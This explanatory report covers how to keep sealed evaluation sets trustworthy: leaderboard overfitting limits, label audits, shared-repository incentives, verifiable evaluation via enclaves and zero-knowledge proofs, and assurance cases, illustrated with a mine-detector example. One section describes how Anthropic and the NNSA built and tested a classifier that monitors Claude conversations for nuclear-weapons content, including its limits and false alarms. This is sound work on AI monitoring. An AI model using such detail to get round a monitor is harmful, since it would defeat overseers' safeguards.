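Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a method that lets developers ask many more questions. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-back data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they aren't, the developer gets a score with random noise added. With n held-back cases, the number of questions developers can safely ask grows exponentially with n, provided the number of times the scores disagree grows no faster than n².

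This result is strong for large test sets but less useful for rare failures. It describes how the limits grow, which helps little when n is 28, and the noise would hide differences of a few targets. The method also works best when the training data resembles the sealed data. A team that trains mainly on synthetic images will often find that its scores on the two datasets disagree, as Thales did, and every disagreement uses up part of the allowance.

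A simpler method comes from machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard ranks them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes showing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounding it to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 80, a score of 83 would still appear as 80, and a score of 86 would appear as 85. Entrants can't tell whether a small change helped, so they have less information to exploit.

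When Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard of the kind used by Kaggle, a competition website, its accuracy fell rapidly as submissions increased, while their own method showed only a small bias. In theory, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions k. With n test cases, the error of the new method grows no faster than

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Because this error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, halving it takes eight times as many cases. However, the same paper's analysis of submissions to a real Kaggle competition showed little overfitting, so repeated testing doesn't always do much harm. This result is more reassuring for competitions with large test sets than for a sealed test with a few dozen targets.

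These protections depend on the custodian knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A custodian should therefore count all submissions from one company together, including those from its subsidiaries and contractors.

### Limits, feedback and renewal

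A custodian with few positive cases should set the number of attempts in advance, report only a pass or a fail, and log every run. Developers will object that a "fail" doesn't help them repair anything, so they should get detailed feedback on other cases, in the controlled tier.

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes MIDRC's contest, which worked much like this. Entrants trained programs to grade the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays, then sent the programs to the organisers in software containers, packages that run the same way on any computer. The organisers first ran them on 197 hidden cases and posted the scores so that entrants could improve their programs. They then ran the final versions on another 814 hidden cases. Each entrant could submit up to three programs for that final test and saw no results until the contest was over.

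If officials allow more than a pass or fail, the custodian can report recall as a rounded figure. In a test with 28 targets, each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points of recall, so rounding to the nearest 10 points will usually hide a change in the result for a single target. It will also hide real improvements of that size, but 28 targets are too few to confirm those anyway.

The custodian eventually has to replace the sealed cases, and for rare failures it can do so only as fast as new cases become available. If members contribute 12 confirmed mines a year, replacing a set of 51 takes just over four years. A limit of ten attempts per set would then give each developer two or three attempts a year. MIDRC withholds the cases for a contest only until it ends, and a custodian could likewise move retired cases to the controlled tier, where developers can learn from them. The new set may be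 harder or easier than the old one, so the custodian should run one unchanged detector on both. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a fall in scores comes from the detectors or the mines.

### Faulty tests and shared faults

Even a respected test collection may contain many faulty cases. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for AI systems, and estimated that about 30 percent of its public tasks were broken. If every broken task rejected correct answers, a perfect programmer would score about 70 percent on the public tasks, and developers might spend months trying to fix failures caused by the test.

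Safety tests can tolerate far fewer label errors. Three misses among about 300 targets lower the recall that the test can support from 99 to 97.4 percent. If three boulders are mislabelled as targets and the detector correctly ignores them, they count as three misses. The share of wrong labels therefore has to be well below the failure rate the test is meant to demonstrate.

When the custodian re-examines the cases that a detector failed, it should also check a random sample of the cases the detector passed, and the people checking shouldn't know which are which. Checking only the failures would correct the mistakes that lowered the detector's score but not those that raised it, so the score could only rise.

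Some cases have no clear right answer. In the MIDRC contest, three radiologists graded each test X-ray, and the organisers combined their grades by taking medians. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three sets of grades agreed with one another at 0.68 to 0.74, while the best program agreed with the combined grades at 0.885. The program wasn't necessarily better than a radiologist, because a median of three grades is steadier than any one of them and therefore easier to match. Because experts can disagree this much, a repository should keep each expert's answer as well as the combined one, so that users can distinguish a detector's disagreement with a split panel from the different kind of error it makes when it disagrees with a unanimous one.

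A fault in a shared test can affect everyone who uses it. In 2026, one flawed scenario at Irregular, a company that tests AI models, affected several AI developers. If each developer had written its own test, one mistake would probably have affected only one of them. When five companies pass the same faulty test, their results may look like independent confirmation, but they are hardly better evidence than one result.

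To deal with faulty test cases, the custodian keeps a list of who has used each version of each case. When somebody finds a fault, the custodian tells everyone who used that case and marks the affected results. A new scenario can go to one developer first, in an environment where a mistake can't do damage outside the test. Developers should also keep some private tests, because results from the shared collection won't reveal its own faults.

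### Who pays and who contributes

Public money started most of these collections. The US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering funds MIDRC, and two other US programmes, ARPA-H and NAIRR, joined it as the collection expanded to cancer and other diseases (OHIF's *The Medical Imaging Data Resource Center (MIDRC)*). The British government, including its innovation agency, Innovate UK, supported Safety Pool (Highways News' *WMG builds world’s largest public AV scenario database*). But research grants end, and a sealed test needs staff and new cases for as long as anyone relies on it. Developers' fees could pay for that, but a custodian that depends on developers for income has a reason to keep them happy. A flat yearly fee is safer than a charge per test, which would reward the custodian for allowing too many attempts.

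Funding a shared repository is easier than getting failure cases to put in it. Zheng and colleagues note that companies often keep reliability data secret. A company that contributes a failure may reveal a weakness to its customers and let its rivals learn from it. If companies can use the repository without contributing, each does best by using other companies' cases and sharing none of its own.

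Safety Pool addresses this by giving contributors credits for each scenario they submit, based on how unusual and how valid it is, which they can use to access other scenarios. Scoring for originality discourages people from submitting many versions of the same situation with slightly different speeds. But a company can also earn credits for a scenario its engineers invented, which is less valuable to others than one in which its car failed. A repository for rare failures could award more credits for real cases, and more still for those that come with exposure data.

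Prizes can attract developers to a test. The MIDRC contest offered $50,000 in total and, for the two best entrants, help with the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process. Winners had to publish their programs to collect the money. Nine programs reached the final test. The prizes did not bring in new cases, because the hospitals' images were already in the collection.

Help with approval may be worth more to a company than cash. MIDRC (2023) presents its sealed data as a way of "lowering the barrier to AI validation for FDA submissions". A regulator that accepted results from a sealed test could limit access to companies that contribute cases, which would give them a commercial reason to share. Requiring companies to report data has also worked. California has disengagement records, and the mileage that makes them useful, because companies had to report both to test on public roads.

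Contributors need some protection in return. The custodian can remove a contributor's name from a case before anyone else sees it, but should keep a private record of who supplied it. A company has an unfair advantage on failures it has already studied and fixed, so if one manufacturer supplied 15 of the 40 sealed mines, the custodian should test its detector on only the other 25. A perfect score would then support a recall of 89 percent instead of 93 percent. To compensate large contributors for this weaker result, the custodian could give them priority when new cases arrive from other members.

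## Assemble evidence that others can check, including when it is secret

Suppose a survey ship meets a mine about once in 10,000 hours at sea, and its owner wants it to pass an undetected mine no more than once in a million hours, so its detector can miss at most 1 percent of mines. Four organisations hold real cases that nobody used for training: a navy has 30, an allied navy 14, a survey company 9 and a university 7. The detector finds all 60. By the usual calculation for a test without failures, this supports only a miss rate of at most 4.9 percent, or one undetected mine per 205,000 hours, which is about five times the owner's limit.

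The example is invented, but a regulator reviewing a real system would face the same difficulties. She has to check whether the detector found all 60 mines, even though the two navies' 44 recordings are classified. Then she and the owner have to decide what to do about the shortfall.

### Three ways to check a result

Rerunning the same test on the same files shows whether the team ran it properly and counted correctly. Repeating the method on other mines shows whether the result depended on those 60. An independent reviewer judges whether detecting 60 mines is a good enough reason to send the ship out. A result can pass one check and fail another. If the 60 recordings had leaked into the training data, for example, every rerun would still give 60 out of 60, even if the system missed other mines.

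Each check needs different records:

| Record | To rerun the test | To repeat it on other data | To judge the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact file and alarm threshold | The same | Which version the ship will use |
| Data version | The exact recordings and labels | How the team collected and labelled them | How they differ from the ship's waters |
| Seeds | The original numbers | Several new ones | Whether the result changes with the seed |
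| Settings | All software and hardware settings | Those that affect the detector | Whether the ship's settings match |
| Exclusions | A list of the cases left out | The rule for leaving them out | Who decided, when and why |
| Failed runs | Error logs | Known causes of crashes | Every run, including discarded ones |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so running the program again with the same seed repeats the same "random" choices. Results can still differ slightly between computers because of rounding, so the team should agree beforehand on how much difference to accept.

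A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. The navy can therefore publish the hash of its 30 recordings before the test without revealing them, and an auditor with clearance can later confirm that nobody swapped any of them.

Teams are most likely to omit failed runs and excluded data from their evidence. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector, each of which misses 5 percent of mines. Any one version has a 4.6 percent chance of finding all 60 mines in the test. If the versions' misses are unrelated, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A reader who sees only that score will think the detector is better than it is. Excluding data can mislead readers as much. If the team had started with 63 recordings and dropped three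 misses because of "poor sound quality", the true upper bound on the miss rate would be about 12 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

When another team repeats the test on new mines, a different score doesn't necessarily contradict the first. Suppose the detector finds 18 of the 20 mines in the second test. If the miss rate were the same in both tests, there would be about a 6 percent chance that both misses fell among those 20 mines. That is low enough to justify comparing the test conditions, but not accusing anyone of reporting a false result.

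Independent judgement is the hardest check to standardise. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people involved in certifying machinery, warns that auditors may reach different conclusions about the same assurance case. It adds that auditing requires expertise in both safety and data science. A regulator could ask two assessors to write their opinions separately, then publish any disagreements.

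### Five ways to make secret evidence checkable

The university can publish its seven recordings, but the navies can't publish theirs. There are several substitutes for publication, and they establish different things:

| Method | What it shows an outsider | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared assessor | A qualified person examined the real evidence | The assessor's skill, independence and freedom to criticise |
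| Sealed container at the data holder | The holder reports a score for an identified program | The holder's honesty, data and labels |
| Signed hardware attestation | A particular model, test and dataset produced the score | The chipmaker, whoever has the machine, and the data |
| Cryptographic proof | A model with a particular hash produced the outputs | The proof software and the data |
| Unclassified summary | What the team claims | Everything behind the claim |

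Of these, only the cleared assessor can notice a boulder labelled as a mine. With only 60 labels, she should check them all. If she checked 20 and found no mistakes, up to six of the other 40 could still be wrong, at 95 percent confidence.

A security clearance doesn't qualify someone to assess AI. CETaS (2024), a British research centre on technology and security, wrote that nobody had yet proposed a concrete way to meet the particular requirements of UK national security when assuring AI from outside suppliers. A navy that chooses its own assessor may also choose one who rarely objects. The regulator should at least learn who appointed the assessor, which recordings she opened and whether she could report a problem without the navy's approval.

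If the manufacturer supplies its software in a sealed container, the navy runs it itself, as hospitals do with MedPerf, so the regulator has only the navy's word for the result. The navy could also run the container on the university's seven public recordings. If the output matched the known results, this would show that the software works on the navy's computer, but not that the navy tested it on the right mines.

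### Signed results and mathematical proofs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce this reliance on the data holder by running the test inside an enclave, the protected part of a processor that hospitals used to combine model updates. Outsiders can inspect the enclave's software, and the developer and the auditor check the chip's signature before sending in the encrypted model, test program and data. The enclave releases a single result and a signed statement linking it to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data. Both go into a public log.

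The regulator could then confirm which model received the score and, after an accident, check whether the ship was using that model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that operators of driverless cars could provide the same evidence in court.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Amazon's enclaves with a small language model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which was also about 110 times faster. They expect that enclaves on graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times. Even the higher cost would hardly matter for 60 sonar images.

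Limited memory caused a more serious difficulty for safety testing because the researchers had to compress the model. On one benchmark, the compressed version answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the original. An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from a particular original, but that doesn't show that both fail in the same rare cases. The team should therefore test the original if that is the version the ship uses.

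People with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack that defeats the latest protections from three chipmakers. The attacker has to fit a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot and break into the core of the operating system. A signed result is therefore much weaker evidence if the manufacturer under test keeps the machine than if an independent custodian does. A signature on one perfect run also doesn't rule out 19 worse runs that the manufacturer left out, unless the enclave's software has to log every run.

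Cryptographic proofs avoid the reliance on hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs to verify test results for models whose parameters stay secret (*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, 2024). Their software converts a model into a series of arithmetic steps. For each test case, it produces a short proof that a model with a particular hash turns the given input into the recorded output. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers.

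Making the proofs is slow. Each one took 3.1 seconds for an image model with 19,800 parameters. For a small language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. Sixty proofs at that speed would take almost two days, and many image detectors have millions of parameters. South and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their system could not yet handle the most advanced models.

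The basic method also makes the test inputs public, which neither navy would accept. A proof can instead hide the inputs and outputs and show only the score, but South and colleagues point out that a score on unknown data means nothing by itself. Someone trustworthy still has to confirm that the secret recordings show real mines.

After deployment, a user can also challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested model. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

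An unclassified summary gives outsiders specific claims to question, although it can't prove them. For the ship, it should report that the detector found 60 mines out of 60 on its first attempt and that the true miss rate could be 4.9 percent. It should also include the number of recordings the team excluded and any objections from the assessor. The regulator could reasonably accept this summary along with sealed containers at both navies and a cleared assessor who checks all 44 classified labels. Attestation would be most useful if the manufacturer refused to give the navies a copy of its model.

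### A nuclear classifier tested on invented conversations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, knows what information would help someone build one, but much of that knowledge is secret. In April 2024, its staff began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would share dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

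After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that permitted sharing. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

Anthropic and the NNSA still needed cases to test the classifier on. The NNSA could not hand over secrets, and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. The NNSA used its secret knowledge to shape the test, through warning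 signs, examples and corrections, without giving Anthropic the knowledge itself.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning nuclear weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, the classifier missed about 11 of 220 concerning prompts and labelled about 80 benign ones correctly.

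Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. Even if the prompts were a random sample of harmless nuclear conversations, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7 percent, or 37,000 per million such conversations. The miss rate could likewise be about 8 percent. Anthropic wrote the prompts to be clear examples of harmful or harmless conversations, so they were not a random sample.

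Results on real conversations were less clear. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know the classifier was running, also sent Claude deliberately dangerous prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for them.

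Outsiders can check that the published percentages are consistent with one another, but they can't rerun the test because the announcement includes neither the prompts nor the warning signs. They would also find it hard to test the classifier through Claude, because the classifier monitored only some conversations. For everything else, they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the NNSA's checks. The agency was well placed to judge whether a prompt was dangerous. It could also judge whether the prompts covered the most dangerous questions, but Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it did.

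It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds inflated the score. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the last round reused earlier prompts, the classifier may have learned those particular examples. The NNSA could have settled this without revealing a secret by stating the number of prompts of each kind, the number of rounds, and whether the last round used new prompts.

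### Joining unlike evidence in an assurance case

Test scores are only part of what the regulator needs. The ship's assurance case also depends on logbooks, expert opinion and file records:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The ship meets a mine at most once in 10,000 hours | Logs show 20 mines in 200,000 hours | The true rate could be one in 6,900 hours |
| The detector misses at most 1% of mines | It found all 60 real mines | This supports only 4.9% |
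| The 60 mines resemble those the ship will meet | Seabed maps and expert opinion | Only four of them lay in mud |
| The labels are correct | An assessor checked all 60 | Some objects are hard to identify |
| The ship uses the tested software | The hashes match | The ship's sonar may have different settings |

The team can't average the five claims, because the main claim needs all of them to be true. Excellent labels don't make up for a miss rate that is too high. If each claim had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, there could be up to a 25 percent chance that at least one was. An error in one claim can also change what another requires. If the ship actually met a mine every 6,900 hours, its detector could miss only 0.69 percent of them.

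*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for such arguments. Empirical evidence comes from tests, comparative evidence measures a system against a baseline, model-based evidence comes from risk calculations where tests are incomplete, and mechanistic evidence explains why a model behaves as it does. For the ship, a mechanistic study might show that the detector relies on acoustic shadows. This would suggest testing it on mines that cast faint shadows, though it would not give a failure rate.

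Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes doubts, called defeaters, an explicit part of the assurance case (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025). A defeater for the ship might be that all four holders found their mines with sonar, so the 60 cases leave out any mines that sonar tends to miss. The team then has to answer the objection or leave it in the assurance case, where the regulator can see it.

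UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must cover and warns that even meeting all its requirements may not be enough. According to UL, it doesn't set performance levels or pass marks. Companies must assess themselves and obtain an independent assessment. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the independent assessor could be an employee of the company, so a reader has reason to ask who employs the assessor.

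ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), concentrates on how to build an argument for each project that the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO explains that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for the document to specify in detail what makes the risk low enough. It has sections on numerical targets and qualitative arguments, re-evaluating the argument periodically, and approving a system again after retraining. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how it fits with an older standard, ISO 26262, in a system that estimates a battery's charge. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 covers the ordinary components and the complete function.

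JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is more specific about records. It requires separate training, test and verification data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. Projects must record where data came from, keep it under version control, and supply each model with a list of its assumptions and known errors. They must also analyse any differences between the test and operating environments. A model built from classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data, and combining data may raise the level further. A detector trained on both navies' recordings could therefore be harder to share than either navy's recordings alone.

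The ministry describes the directive as an ideal that not every project can meet yet. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says that the directive's requirements to monitor systems and assure them again after changes have not yet become concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore deliver a well-documented detector in 2026 and have no contractual duty to re-examine it in 2027.

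The owner and the regulator have to choose and defend the limit of one undetected mine passed by a ship per million hours, because none of the three documents sets it.

### What to do when 60 cases are not enough

The owner can't claim that the ship meets its target, but it can ask the regulator to accept a weaker one. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a project to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the technology or people it replaces. If human sonar operators miss 10 percent of mines, the 60 cases support a claim that the detector misses fewer. If the original target has to stay, the owner has four legitimate ways to close the gap between the evidence and the target.

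An independent second barrier is usually the most practical option. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI can create risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case, and says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve them without safeguards in the design of the wider system. If the ship also carries a magnetic sensor, that sensor has to catch about 80 percent of the mines the detector misses to reach the target. Catching 14 out of 14 such mines would show this, with at least 90 percent confidence in both results together. But the detector missed none of the 60 mines, so there are no missed mines to test the sensor on.

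The team could argue instead that the two sensors fail independently, because one responds to sound and the other to metal. If the magnetic sensor also found all 60 mines, multiplying the two bounds would give a combined miss rate of 0.24 percent, or one undetected mine per 4.2 million hours. The claim could then still hold if the sensors shared some weakness, as long as the magnetic sensor missed no more than one in five of the mines that got past the detector. A plastic mine buried in silt might escape both, so the team should stage a trial with dummy mines that are hard for the sonar to detect.

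The owner could also limit where the ship goes. With a miss rate of up to 4.9 percent, the ship would meet its target in waters where it encountered a mine no more than once in about 49,000 hours. To show that an area is this safe, the owner would need logs of about 146,000 hours in which no mine was found. Restricting the ship to one type of seabed helps less, because it leaves fewer test cases. If 40 of the 60 mines lay on sand, the upper bound on the miss rate for sand alone would be 7.2 percent. The owner could also combine limits on where the ship goes with the second barrier. In waters with half as many mines, the magnetic sensor would have to catch only 59 percent of the detector's misses.

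Collecting more real cases is the easiest option to explain, but the slowest. The detector would have to find another 239 mines without missing one. A fleet that spends 100,000 hours a year at sea will meet about ten mines a year, so this would take 24 years. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would have only a 30 percent chance of finding all 239.

The last option is to give limited credit for simulation. The UK Ministry of Defence advises validating synthetic data from the AI's perspective rather than a person's. The assessor might agree in advance to count 20 simulated mines as one real mine, provided the data passes this check and the results are corrected for any error the paired tests reveal. She might also cap the credit at the number of real cases. If the detector found all 1,200 simulated mines, they would count as 60 cases and bring the total to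 120. The bound would then fall to 2.5 percent, or one undetected mine per 406,000 hours.

The ratio of 20 to one is a judgement, and the assurance case should present it as one and report the bounds with and without simulation. The cap is essential because without it, 4,780 simulated mines would nominally meet the target, even though four-fifths of the evidence would come from the simulator.

### When one of the 60 turns out to be a miss

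Suppose the owner installs the magnetic sensor and the ship goes into service. A year later, an assessor re-examines the recordings and finds that the detector had missed a mine. The alarm was for a boulder 40 metres away, but the scoring program had counted any alarm within 50 metres of a mine as a hit.

The detector's score is now 59 out of 60, and the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 4.9 to 7.7 percent, which corresponds to one undetected mine per 130,000 hours. The magnetic sensor must now catch 87 percent of the detector's misses, up from 80. To show from real cases alone that the detector misses no more than 1 percent, the team would need 473 mines with no further misses.

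The team should first save the model, the recording and the logs, and rerun the case to confirm the miss. It should then rescore all 60 cases, because the same mistake could have hidden other misses. The rescorers shouldn't know which case prompted the review, or they may look at it more carefully than the rest.

The missed mine was one of four in mud, so the miss rate there could be as high as 75 percent. If the crew can recognise mud, the ship should avoid it until the team knows more. If the team also removed mud from the claim, it could report 56 mines found out of 56, which would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 5.2 percent. That bound would be too favourable, because the team would have chosen the exclusion after seeing where the miss was. A fair test of the narrower claim would use new mines on other seabeds.

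Next, the engineers look for a cause. They might suspect that mines in mud cast faint acoustic shadows and that the detector relies on shadows. If so, it should also do worse on other objects with faint shadows, including dummy mines and wrecks on sand.

Once they have changed the detector, they need four tests:

| Test | What a good result shows | Does it support the main claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The missed mine | The change works on this mine | No, because the engineers designed the change around it |
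| 29 new mines in mud, all found | Recall in mud is at least 90% | Only for mud |
| The other 59 mines, all found | The detector hasn't lost these abilities | Only if the engineers didn't use them to make the change |
| New mines from all the ship's waters | The new version works more generally | Yes |

The UK Ministry of Defence similarly requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, partly to check whether the model has forgotten something it had learned. The new mines in mud could be dummies, since real ones are so scarce, but the assurance case should record whether real or dummy mines were used.

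If the team discards the old score, it will need 60 new mines without a miss to get back to a bound of 4.9 percent, but only 36 if it keeps the old score, including the miss, and assumes that the change didn't affect reliability. That assumption is cautious only if the change didn't make the detector worse, which is another reason to retest the other 59 mines.

The owner then updates the assurance case with the new bound, the flaw in the scoring program and the tests of the new version. The regulator decides whether to approve it. The public summary should keep the original claim of 60 out of 60 beside the correction, because other organisations may have relied on that claim when they bought the same detector.
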